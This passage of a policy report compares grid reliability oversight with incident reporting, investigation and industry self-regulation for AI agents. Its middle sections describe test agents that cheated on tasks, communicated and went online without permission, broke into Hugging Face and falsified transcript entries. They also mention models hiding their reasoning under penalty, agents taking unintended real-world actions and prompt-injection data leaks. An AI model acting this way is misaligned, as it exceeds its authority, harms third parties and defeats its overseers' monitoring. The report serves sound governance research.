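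The disagreement over imports is easier to judge. *Review of NERC's 2026 Summer Reliability Assessment* (Brooks, 2026) suggests that New England and the Northwest would have enough power even in extreme summer conditions if likely new plants and imports without firm contracts are counted. NERC counted only 409 MW of contracted imports for New England, although a new line from Québec can deliver up to 1,200 MW. That would easily cover the shortfall of just over 200 MW in New England's worst scenario. Québec's own demand peaks in winter, so it may well have power to spare in July. It might have none in a January cold spell, so leaving uncontracted imports out of a winter forecast is more defensible.

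Some of NERC's assumptions may be too optimistic. It assumes that power plants will be available about as often as in the past, although conventional plants broke down unusually often in 2025. For Texas, it also assumes that operators could cut demand by 53.1 GW in 2030, mostly by switching off large sites that have not been built yet.

### When a warning changes the outcome

Comparing these forecasts with a single year's actual shortages is a weak test, because an area that just meets the target of one day in ten years has about a 90% chance of getting through any given year without a shortage. Combining many areas and years would give a better test. If the forecast for each of 20 areas were 0.1 days of shortage a year, the areas should have about ten days of shortage in total over five years. Even this would be a rough test, because one storm can cause shortages in several areas at once.

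Forecasts are harder to check because people act on them. NERC expects a winter shortfall in MISO from 2028. If new plants open in time and there is no shortage, MISO may have heeded a correct warning, or demand may have grown so slowly that it never needed the plants. FERC approved MISO's fast-track program for new plants in July 2025, six months before NERC published this forecast, so the forecast can't have prompted the program, though earlier warnings might have.

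Scoring a warning as wrong whenever no shortage follows would punish the most useful warnings. But NERC shouldn't be able to excuse every false alarm by saying that the industry responded, either. It could reduce the problem by checking the parts of each forecast separately:

- whether demand matched the forecast, after adjusting for the weather
- whether plants opened and closed when their owners said they would
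- whether plants broke down as often as the model assumed
- which decisions people made after the warning, and whether they made them because of it

NERC could then rerun the old model with actual demand and breakdowns, but without the plants that were built or kept open in response to the warning. If the model still showed a shortage, the warning was probably justified. People could still disagree about why an owner kept a plant open, but they would have much less to argue about than if they knew only that there were no blackouts.

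### Forecasts as evidence for emergency orders

NERC cannot order a power plant to stay open, but the US Department of Energy can under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act if it finds an emergency. Since May 2025, the department has used this authority to order several old plants to stay open. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) lists affected coal plants in Michigan, Indiana, Washington and Colorado. The department has cited NERC's forecasts as evidence in many of these orders.

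The J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan was the first. Its owner planned to close it 15 years early, and MISO approved the closure in March 2022 after finding that it would not harm reliability, according to Power Magazine's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders*. On May 23, 2025, shortly before the plant was due to close, the Department of Energy ordered it to remain available. The order cited NERC's summer assessment for that year, which rated MISO at elevated risk. The department relied on the same rating in its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing*, which defended a later order for Campbell.

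By NERC's definition, an elevated rating means that reserves could run low in conditions worse than normal. That is weak evidence of an emergency on its own, since 13 of the 23 areas have an elevated or high rating at some point before 2031. NERC's next summer assessment weakened the case for Campbell further. It left out the plants that the department had ordered to stay open and still rated MISO normal. (Its table gives Campbell 760 MW, the same as the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania, while Power Magazine gives 1,560 MW, so one row probably repeats the other by mistake.)

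The department renewed the Campbell order on May 19, 2026, the day NERC had planned to publish that assessment. Electric Energy Online (2026) reports that the department this time cited MISO's high-risk rating in the ten-year assessment. That rating begins in 2028, but the order ran only until August 16, 2026. In *Request for Intervention, Rehearing and Stay*, Michigan Attorney General Nessel asked the department to reconsider the order.

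A reasonable argument for looking that far ahead is that an owner may not be able to reopen a coal plant once the staff and equipment are gone, so keeping it open for two years could be cheaper than replacing it in 2028. NERC recommends that states and grid operators have ways to delay retirements when they need a plant for reliability. But customers may pay for a plant they turn out not to need, and most people would not call a risk two years away an emergency.

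The department has used NERC's other forecasts in the same way. Its order for the Centralia plant in Washington cited NERC's *2025–2026 Winter Reliability Assessment* (2025) and a consultancy's estimate that the region will need nearly 9,000 MW of new capacity by 2030. The order is an exhibit to the State of Washington's *Motion to Intervene, Request for Rehearing, and Motion for Stay*.

The order for the Stanton plant in Florida is harder to defend on NERC's evidence. The department found an emergency in the Florida Peninsula, one of NERC's assessment areas, according to the copy of the order that the Environmental Defense Fund (2026) attached to a court filing in August. Opponents argue in the *DOE Order No. 202-26-26 Stanton Rehearing Request* that NERC's ten-year assessment contains no evidence of one. NERC's figures support them. NERC rates the area normal, expects no shortages in either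 year it simulated, and projects a reserve margin above 21% through 2030, against a target of 15%.

Courts may or may not examine the forecasts this closely. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard the Campbell case in May 2026 and does not appear to have ruled yet. S&P Global reports that the government's lawyer called NERC's 2025 summer assessment the key evidence. But Inside Climate News' *What Is an Energy Emergency?* reports that the government also argued that it alone can decide whether an energy emergency exists. If the judges accept that argument, the accuracy of NERC's ratings may matter little in court.

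These orders also give utilities a reason to consider how others will use the projections they send to NERC. A utility that wants to close a plant on schedule could be tempted to overstate its future supply, and one that hopes to build new plants could be tempted to overstate demand. NERC could make overstatement harder by printing each area's past forecast errors next to its new forecast, so that officials and judges could see how far to trust the new one.

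## Reporting and investigating incidents among AI agents

NERC can decide whether a disturbance is an event by checking a number, such as 2,000 MW of lost generation. Harm caused by AI agents has no common unit like the megawatt. When agents with different owners cause harm together, each owner may see only a small loss, so someone has to recognise that the losses belong to one event before anyone can report it.

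### What would count as an event

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development defines an AI incident as an event in which one or more AI systems lead to certain harms, including injury, disruption of critical infrastructure and damage to property. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that other definitions count near misses as incidents. They also found no settled answer to when an incident begins and ends, or whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

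When nine solar plants on the grid stop after one lightning strike, the outages clearly belong to one event, but AI agents can affect one another for months without a single trigger like that. A workable rule would be to treat harms as one event if the agents influenced one another or failed for the same reason, and to add up the harm to everyone affected.

The following scale is this reference's own proposal, and no regulator uses it.

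| Level | Owners affected | Combined loss | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | A person or safeguard stopped the agents before they affected anyone |
| 1 | 1–9 | Under $100,000 | Agents exceeded their instructions, and their owner promptly stopped them |
| 2 | 10–99 | $100,000 to under $1 million | Agents exceeded their instructions, and their owner noticed only later |
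| 3 | 100–999 | $1 million to under $100 million | Agents took control of systems that nobody had given them |
| 4 | 1,000–9,999 | $100 million to under $1 billion | Owners needed more than a day to stop the agents after trying to |
| 5 | 10,000 or more | $1 billion or more | Nobody could stop the agents |

As in NERC's system, an event takes the highest level it reaches in any column. A death or serious injury puts an event at Level 4 or above. An event at Levels 1 to 4 moves up one level if the harm or unauthorized activity continues for more than a week. Duration can't set the level by itself, because an agent may have a harmless quirk for years. Owners would send a short notice for events at Level 1 and above and join a full analysis for those at Level 3 and above. Reporting Level 0 events would be voluntary.

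The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes warning levels for loss of control, from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (the mechanisms of control are fundamentally compromised). A scale for agents with many owners also has to count the owners and money involved, because agents can cause harm together even when each one follows its instructions. The money bands here are guesses, and a supervisor would probably have to revise them, as NERC revised its threshold for solar plants.

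Suppose a hospital's AI purchasing agent mistakes a message from a supplier's AI sales agent for a manager's instruction and prepares a $2 million order, which a clerk notices and cancels. The incident is Level 0, but without the clerk it would have been Level 3. FERC's objection to a "no harm, no foul" theory applies here too, so the incident report should give both levels. To limit guesswork, whoever assigns the higher level should assume only that the clerk's check had failed.

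Suppose 80 delivery companies use agents to book unloading slots at 30 warehouses. Each agent sees slots selling out sooner, so it books earlier and reserves a few spares, which makes slots sell out even sooner. Over six months, each company pays about $1,500 a month for slots it doesn't use. No agent has exceeded its instructions, and each company thinks prices have gone up.

The combined loss of $720,000 across 80 owners puts the incident at Level 2, and its duration raises it to Level 3. A company that counted only its own $9,000 loss would rate it no higher than Level 2, and would more likely report nothing. The scale gives a sensible rating once somebody has found the failure, but it doesn't help anyone find it, which would take someone who can compare bookings across the warehouses.

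### A notice first, the cause later

Separating quick notices from slower analysis, as the grid does, would suit agents well. A first notice should identify whose agents are involved, which systems they have reached and which other owners may be affected, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer. It should also include whether the agents are still running because, unlike a tripped line, which stays off until it is reconnected, agents may keep acting while their owner prepares the notice.

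Finding the cause of an incident requires records that outsiders rarely see. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built and trained the agent. Contextual factors come from its task, tools and information. Cognitive errors are mistakes in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did. The paper also identifies three kinds of records that investigators need, which would apply to the hospital case as follows.

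| Record | Examples | What it could show about the hospital's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Messages, actions, and the "chain of thought", the text a model writes while working through a task | Whether it mistook the supplier for a manager or knew the difference and ordered anyway |
| System documentation and access | Standing instructions, training methods, and the software that connects the model to its tools | Whether the software labelled messages with their sender |
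| Tool information | What each tool can do, its permissions and its known faults | Why the agent could prepare a $2 million order at all |

As with the solar plants, the remedy depends on which cause investigators focus on. The hospital could lower the agent's spending limit, the software's maker could label senders, and the model's developer could train it to be more suspicious.

A model's chain of thought is useful evidence but can mislead. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide what it was doing. Investigators would therefore need to know how developers trained a model before deciding how far to trust its chain of thought.

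Companies also have to keep the records long enough. A supervisor could copy NERC's data retention hold, but it would have to send the hold to every owner involved. In the warehouse case, investigators who read one company's log would see an agent making sensible bookings. They would need the combined logs, with synchronized clocks, to see the agents reacting to one another. Such logs may contain private information about users, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that people can sometimes be identified even after companies disguise or combine the data.

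### What a registry of agent incidents can count

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) used public sources to build a collection of coded events similar to the grid's. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. Each record needed a source and a quotation that established the event, and they set aside 52 leads that lacked this support.

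One person assigned or settled the original labels, and a second checked all of them. The second reviewer could see the original labels, so the check doesn't measure how often two people would agree independently. NERC has the same difficulty with its cause codes.

The registry separates actual harm from demonstrations of possible harm. For example, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database in 2025. In contrast, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data, but there was no documented harm to a customer.

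| How the event came to light | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in ordinary use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw disclosed responsibly by a researcher or vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Real harm occurred in 38% of all records, but this share mostly reflects how many researchers publish flaws. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, the share is 24%, rising to 40% if the ten websites that supplied the most records are left out. The share is 54% for fully autonomous systems and 8% for assistants. Kumar and colleagues rightly decline to conclude from this difference that autonomy is dangerous, because the records on autonomous systems come from a different mix of sources and nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble.

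InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents, covers three of the registry's 12 types of attack surface, and an attacker triggers the failure in every test. A company that relied on it would learn nothing about failures like those in the 92 records that had no attacker.

The registry would not contain the warehouse case, because nobody would have published it. Sidhu and colleagues consider the lack of standard monitoring and reporting requirements a significant gap, and found no widely adopted system for near misses. Evidence of an incident may also be split among the model's developer, a cloud provider and the company using the agent. Automated monitoring alone is not enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

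They also ask whether a report should contain enough to establish causes or only identify incidents that deserve investigation. On the grid, separate documents serve these two purposes. A separate analysis is especially important because public summaries can be confusing. For example, one entry in the OECD's public monitor, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), has an AI-generated summary of breaches that had already happened, but its explanation of the classification refers to potential dangers.

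### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, using fewer safeguards than in its public products. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but many found unapproved ways to exchange messages and get online. Hundreds of them then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

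Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled. As in the 2003 blackout, the effects had reached another organisation before the operator understood what was happening.

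OpenAI (2026) published a first notice on July 21 and added to it on July 29. Fortune (2026) reports that on August 26 OpenAI released a 37-page technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis. The analysis is a joint report that Redwood also hosts, so it shouldn't count as two independent confirmations.

| Investigator | Evidence | Causes or motives named | What others could use |
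|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Traces in its own systems | The agents were pursuing a task and were not trying to cause damage | A victim's account of the intrusion |
| OpenAI, with outside security advisers | Its own systems, staff and records of the agents | Cheating on tasks, persistence on apparently impossible ones, unauthorized communication, goals picked up from other agents, missing safeguards and slow escalation | Security fixes, monitoring and clearer rules for stopping a test |
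| METR and Redwood | About 1,300 agent transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and talks with nine OpenAI researchers | Impossible tasks, the agents' belief that a scorer would check their methods, and collaboration | A detailed sequence of events and the limits of the evidence |

The accounts differ somewhat on the agents' motive. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent seemed to be mapping out what it could do, while Fortune said the agents were looking for test answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also says that looking up solutions was a primary driver. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Many already had an answer but wrongly believed the scorer would reject it because they had cheated to get it, a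 mistake OpenAI also describes.

The difference affects the remedy. Hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them, but giving agents an acceptable way to report an impossible task might have. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

### How the investigation compares with the grid's

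NERC can take over the analysis of an event, whereas METR and Redwood could answer only the seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI. These covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the role of the test. The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether safeguards worked, and how well OpenAI had investigated. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though METR and Redwood said it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

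The omissions affect the claim that other developers would most like to check. OpenAI says its current monitoring system, had it been running, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI tested this after the incident, using monitoring it had improved with knowledge of what happened. The result is therefore encouraging but fairly weak evidence that monitoring would catch a different failure.

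Three outside researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. After the researchers pointed out gaps in their early drafts, OpenAI supplied much more data, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide the incident.

The researchers still could not read everything, because some transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the transcripts and could not have finished in the time they had without them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The researchers caught several errors in the agents' work and warned that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

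The records were also incomplete and partly unreliable. On July 6, OpenAI's staff rebuilt a system that agents had disrupted, which erased the messages the agents had left there. The outside team saw only one transcript from before that date. About 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently in small experiments. A data retention hold might have saved the erased messages. Owners would need to keep copies where the agents can't reach them to guard against falsification.

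Others may learn most from what OpenAI knew before July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. The leaders handling the security incident in early July did not know how significant the team's observations were. They fixed a known weakness and restarted the tests.

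On the proposed scale, the May activity would have been Level 2 for loss of control, raised to Level 3 because it lasted more than a week, and would have called for a full analysis. The breach would be Level 4 because the agents took control of other systems and the activity lasted more than a week. The scale was written after the breach, so it is unsurprising that it flags these events. But even a rough rule might have prompted someone to review the May and July signs together. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes a plan to centralize incident response, which could serve the same purpose within one company.

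Publishing helped other companies look for similar incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says developers quickly found incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. A NERC "lesson learned" is meant to prompt this kind of search. Other developers still can't study the training methods behind the behaviour, because OpenAI withheld some of those details as commercial secrets.

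### What the law required by December 2026

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of "frontier" models, which both laws define by the amount of computing used in training. The European Union's AI Act covers a wider range of systems.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | In stages, with most duties for high-risk systems put off until December 2027 or later |
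| What developers must report | "Critical safety incidents" | The same, under California's definition | "Serious incidents" involving high-risk systems or the most capable general-purpose models |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, and a separate notice within 24 hours for the same imminent risks | 2, 10 or 15 days for high-risk systems, depending on the harm, and "without undue delay" for general-purpose models |
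| Confidentiality | Reports are exempt from the state's public records law | Developers file through a secure portal | Authorities must protect confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

New York's 72-hour reporting period begins when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe one has, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The public can also report suspected incidents. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* says the duty to report covers frontier developers generally, while only those with annual revenue above $500 million must register. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes that large developers will face overlapping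 duties in several states, including independent audits in Illinois.

New York's 72-hour deadline may matter less than its definition of an incident. California's SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Arguably, the agents came close to the deception clause by falsifying their records. But if New York reads the same words in the same way, its deadline wouldn't apply to a similar breach in 2027.

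Ziosi (2026) says in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements its law will have effects elsewhere. New York, for example, uses California's definition. The EU's definition is also based mainly on harm that has happened, although it includes serious harm to property. OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the breach, but GovAI notes that the EU does not require an outside investigation after such a notice.

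Neither state law would cover the 80 delivery companies, because they use agents but don't train frontier models. Matias and Zhang argue that independent reporting should also cover freely available models and agents already in wide use. They cite a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that such models could power self-spreading malicious software. A law that covers only the largest developers would be a bit like a grid standard that covers only the largest power plants. Many solar plants once fell outside NERC's rules for that reason.

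The federal government has asked for more incident reporting but has not yet passed a law requiring it. In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents, and it put an official in charge of designing the process, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Bills to make incident reports mandatory had not passed by late November, according to Tam, in *United States*. Anthropic's draft bill would require incident reports to the Department of Commerce and override some state reporting laws, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

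### Which protections would work for AI

The six protections described for NERC would have very different value to the hospital that had a near miss and to a developer whose agents broke into another company.

Anonymity and immunity could work for the hospital much as they do for pilots. Thousands of organizations may use similar purchasing agents, so a report without the hospital's name would still be useful and hard to trace. Promising not to penalise an inadvertent mistake would give up little, since nobody lost anything, and might encourage reports of near misses that no inspector could find.

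Anonymity would do little to protect a developer like OpenAI, because so few companies build comparable models that it would be easy to identify. A utility has the same problem after a large blackout. A regulator's promise of immunity wouldn't stop the victim of an incident from suing, and barring incident reports as evidence would offer little protection because the victim has its own logs.

Confidentiality is more useful to developers, because a full account may contain trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. But other owners may need a warning within hours if they use the same vulnerable software. The supervisor could send them a short alert and keep the rest private.

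Separating analysts from enforcers is hard. In California, developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, while the Attorney General brings cases for penalties. This separates the two roles somewhat, but it doesn't guarantee that reports will be kept from the Attorney General. METR and Redwood have no power to punish anyone, but METR admits in a footnote that they still worried about giving developers a reason not to invite outside investigators, and that this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Even so, investigators who need a company's permission to enter will always have some reason to be gentle. Common Dreams quotes critics who want a federal body modelled on the NTSB, with the power to compel documents and testimony.

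For serious breaches, leniency is probably the best protection to offer developers. A developer could earn it by reporting promptly, keeping its records and giving investigators wide access. As on the grid, the regulator would need to state in advance what leniency it offers and withhold it from companies that conceal incidents.

### Do official inquiries discourage disclosure?

In September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, until October 1 to answer 16 questions about the breach and the company's response, IAPP reports. Senator Richard Blumenthal had set a September 24 deadline in a separate letter, according to midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. On September 30, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI developers.

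The threat of an inquiry gives a company more reason to be vague about an incident's causes than to deny that it happened, as with the 2011 blackout in the Southwest. A developer's lawyer could conclude that a detailed report mainly helps investigators ask better questions. Hawley's inquiry followed OpenAI's own investigation, and his letter referred to OpenAI's reported failure to take precautions. Hugging Face could have revealed the intrusion without OpenAI's help, but not what one of OpenAI's teams saw in May.

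The FTC's investigation is poor evidence for this argument. It reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so the disclosure can't have prompted it, although candid reports could still affect what the FTC asks next.

Disclosures continued after September. In October, Anthropic revealed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department's real website when a practice form failed to load. None of the applications were processed. Hoefer says the company itself reported this and other unintended actions to the government. This is only one company, and it may have had other reasons to disclose, since it filed that month to sell shares to the public and investors would expect to hear about such risks.

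Independent records would be a better test, as they would be for event reports on the grid. Researchers could compare developers' reports with victims' logs to see whether the reports left out more after the inquiries. They could also track how often a developer reveals an incident before anyone else does. GovAI says the public has learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators as well as from developers. If the share first revealed by developers fell while the total number of known incidents held steady, fear of inquiries would be a plausible explanation. Because so few incidents are known, it could take years to detect such a change.

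## Who could monitor an agent ecosystem, and with what measures

To find out whether incidents among agents are becoming more common, someone would have to collect comparable records from many owners every year. No organization appears to do this. Several people have proposed an industry-run body for AI under government oversight, and some name NERC as an example to follow. But they mostly want it to check powerful AI models before release, a narrower job than watching how millions of agents affect one another.

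### Proposals for an industry-run body

In a 2024 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Christopher Covino argued that Congress should copy the grid's arrangement, in which an industry body writes and enforces standards and a government agency approves them. He criticised a Senate plan for favouring rules for businesses that use AI, such as banks and hospitals, over rules for AI developers. He compared this with the aftermath of a faulty CrowdStrike software update that led Delta to cancel flights that year. Delta faced investigations and lawsuits, while he expected CrowdStrike to escape legal consequences.

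The proposals of 2026 mostly copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Mark Thomas, then a law student, argued for this model in April in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026) and worked out the details in July in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published between the two, lists both NERC and FINRA as precedents. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a similar body in July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan to put such a body under the SEC.

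The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes parts of the FINRA model but would divide the work among several bodies.

| Proposal | Members | Main powers | Access to data | Are learning and enforcement separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEPA | AI developers | Write and enforce standards | Not specified | Not addressed |
| Google | Developers of frontier models | Set standards and verify safety practices before release | Confidential reports from yearly outside audits | No, one body would do both |
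| Hassabis | Labs whose models reach set benchmarks | Test models, voluntarily at first, and later keep failing models off the US market | The models, up to 30 days before release | Not addressed |
| Thomas | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations | Write rules, audit companies and impose lighter sanctions | Company practices from training to use | Partly, with separate staff in one body |
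| Cato Institute | Not specified, with a separate body for each kind of risk | Test, audit and set technical standards | Tests and audits, with government compelling disclosure | Mostly, because government would keep the power to punish |

Thomas expects perhaps a dozen members, compared with more than 3,000 for FINRA. A dozen companies are easier to watch, but each has more influence over the rules, so he wants independent board members to outnumber the industry's. This membership would also leave out most of the people an ecosystem supervisor needs to hear from. In the warehouse example, neither the 80 delivery companies nor the warehouses would belong. A modest model that ran half the country's booking agents could also fall below all the proposed thresholds, because they measure what one model can do rather than how many people depend on it.

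The proposals also differ over what the government could do if the industry moved slowly. FERC can order NERC to propose a standard but can't write one, whereas the SEC can change FINRA's rules itself. Thomas would let the AI supervisor set a deadline and then write its own rule if the industry's response was inadequate. The grid's history supports setting a deadline, since most of the delay over solar plants and data centers came before FERC set one. The power to write a rule may matter more in AI than on the grid, because a dozen companies could agree to stall more easily than 1,800.

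Access to data is probably the weakest part of the plans. To protect trade secrets, Google would give auditors "predefined, standardized, and focused sets of documents", and companies could respond to the findings before a report became final. Such documents might show whether a company follows its own procedures, but they would show little about what agents do in use. METR and Redwood needed the agents' transcripts and messages to reconstruct the Hugging Face breach. Thomas proposes broader audits that cover training, internal use and monitoring after release, but they would still examine one developer at a time.

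He also suggests a committee of safety officers from the member companies, modeled on a NERC technical committee, with a direct line to the board. This would be a good place to discuss near misses. But the same body might license the officers who sign off on safety tests, and an officer who could lose that license has a reason to admit less. None of the proposals settles whether the body could use a company's account of an incident against that company. NERC's rules don't protect companies from this, so a body that copied them would have the same problem.

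### Should one body do all of this?

The Cato Institute bases its main objection on the history of finance. A 1934 law left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, with the SEC able to step in if needed. In 1975, after self-regulation had fallen short, Congress gave the SEC much more control over the exchanges' rules and discipline. Cato expects the same to happen in AI, because a private body that could keep a model off the market would hold so much power that courts and politicians would demand close government control. That control would bring the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. Cato cites a federal appeals court's preliminary finding that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

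The grid's history only partly supports this prediction. FERC has gained access to NERC's databases, sent standards back and set deadlines. But NERC still drafts the standards almost twenty years after they became mandatory. One reason may be that NERC mainly fines companies and doesn't normally decide whether they can stay in business.

Cato proposes private evaluation bodies, each answering to an existing agency. One for cyber security might answer to the government's cyber agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. Government could impose sanctions or suspend a model, but the private bodies could do so only if an agency promptly reviewed the decision. This would separate learning from punishment more than the other plans would, although Cato's reasons are largely constitutional. But NERC looks at the whole grid, while each of these bodies would cover only one field,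 which would suit agent ecosystems less well. A run on warehouse slots is neither a cyber attack nor a biological threat, so it might fall outside every body's remit, and a failure that spread from one field to another would pass between bodies.

Others want government to play a larger part. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) would allow self-regulatory bodies only a narrow role. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

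Thomas replies that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets agencies pay. He adds that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies, so a private board may be better protected from politics. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas also considers existing government systems unsuited to detecting these risks, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). These arguments are good for testing frontier models but weaker for an ecosystem supervisor, which would spend much of its time collecting and comparing data, as government statistical offices already do.

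### What companies and Congress have done since September

On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that they had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The body would set standards for tests, incident reports and outside auditors, but its enforcement powers were still unclear. By early December, no reliable source had confirmed that it had opened.

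Without government oversight, the new body would resemble NERC before 2005, when the industry relied on peer pressure. That pressure may be weaker among AI developers, because a badly run utility endangers its neighbours' equipment, while a careless developer may release its product sooner.

The accord that six companies signed at the White House on September 29 is voluntary too. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that no agency supervises the companies and the accord has no penalties. Because the promises are public, the FTC might be able to punish a company that broke them, according to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*.

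AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary newsletter, reports that the FTC's investigation of the industry will compel testimony from METR as well as developers. If that unconfirmed report is right, companies may become more reluctant to let outside researchers examine their incidents.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and several AI bills now compete. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting. Baker Botts explains that Anthropic's draft bill would require outside evaluators to register with the Department of Commerce and report imminent risks within 72 hours, and would allow only a federal judge to halt a model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a plan that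 would require companies to have a federal charter. These plans rely more on government agencies than on an industry-run body. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) points out that divided government makes the timing of any law uncertain.

Some House members have also formed a caucus that intends to assess the causes of AI incidents through its contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services. The caucus could help Congress respond quickly, but it can't replace investigators who can read the logs.

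### Who already has the data

Sidhu and colleagues point out that no single organization can see every sign of harm. The table below and the measures and forecast that follow it are this report's own inferences, except where they name a source.

| Who holds data | What they can count | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Use of their models through their own services | Copies that other people run |
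| Cloud providers | Computing time sold to each customer | What the agents were doing |
| Websites and tools that agents use | Requests from many owners' agents | Why an agent made a request |
| Owners of agents | Their own logs and losses | Other owners' losses |

In the warehouse example, the booking systems hold the best evidence, so a supervisor that collected data only from developers would miss the problem. Thomas would fund his proposed body through a charge on cloud providers, and the records for that charge would also help to measure total computing use. But they would not distinguish computing used by agents from computing used by chatbots or to train new models.

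### What a yearly report would measure

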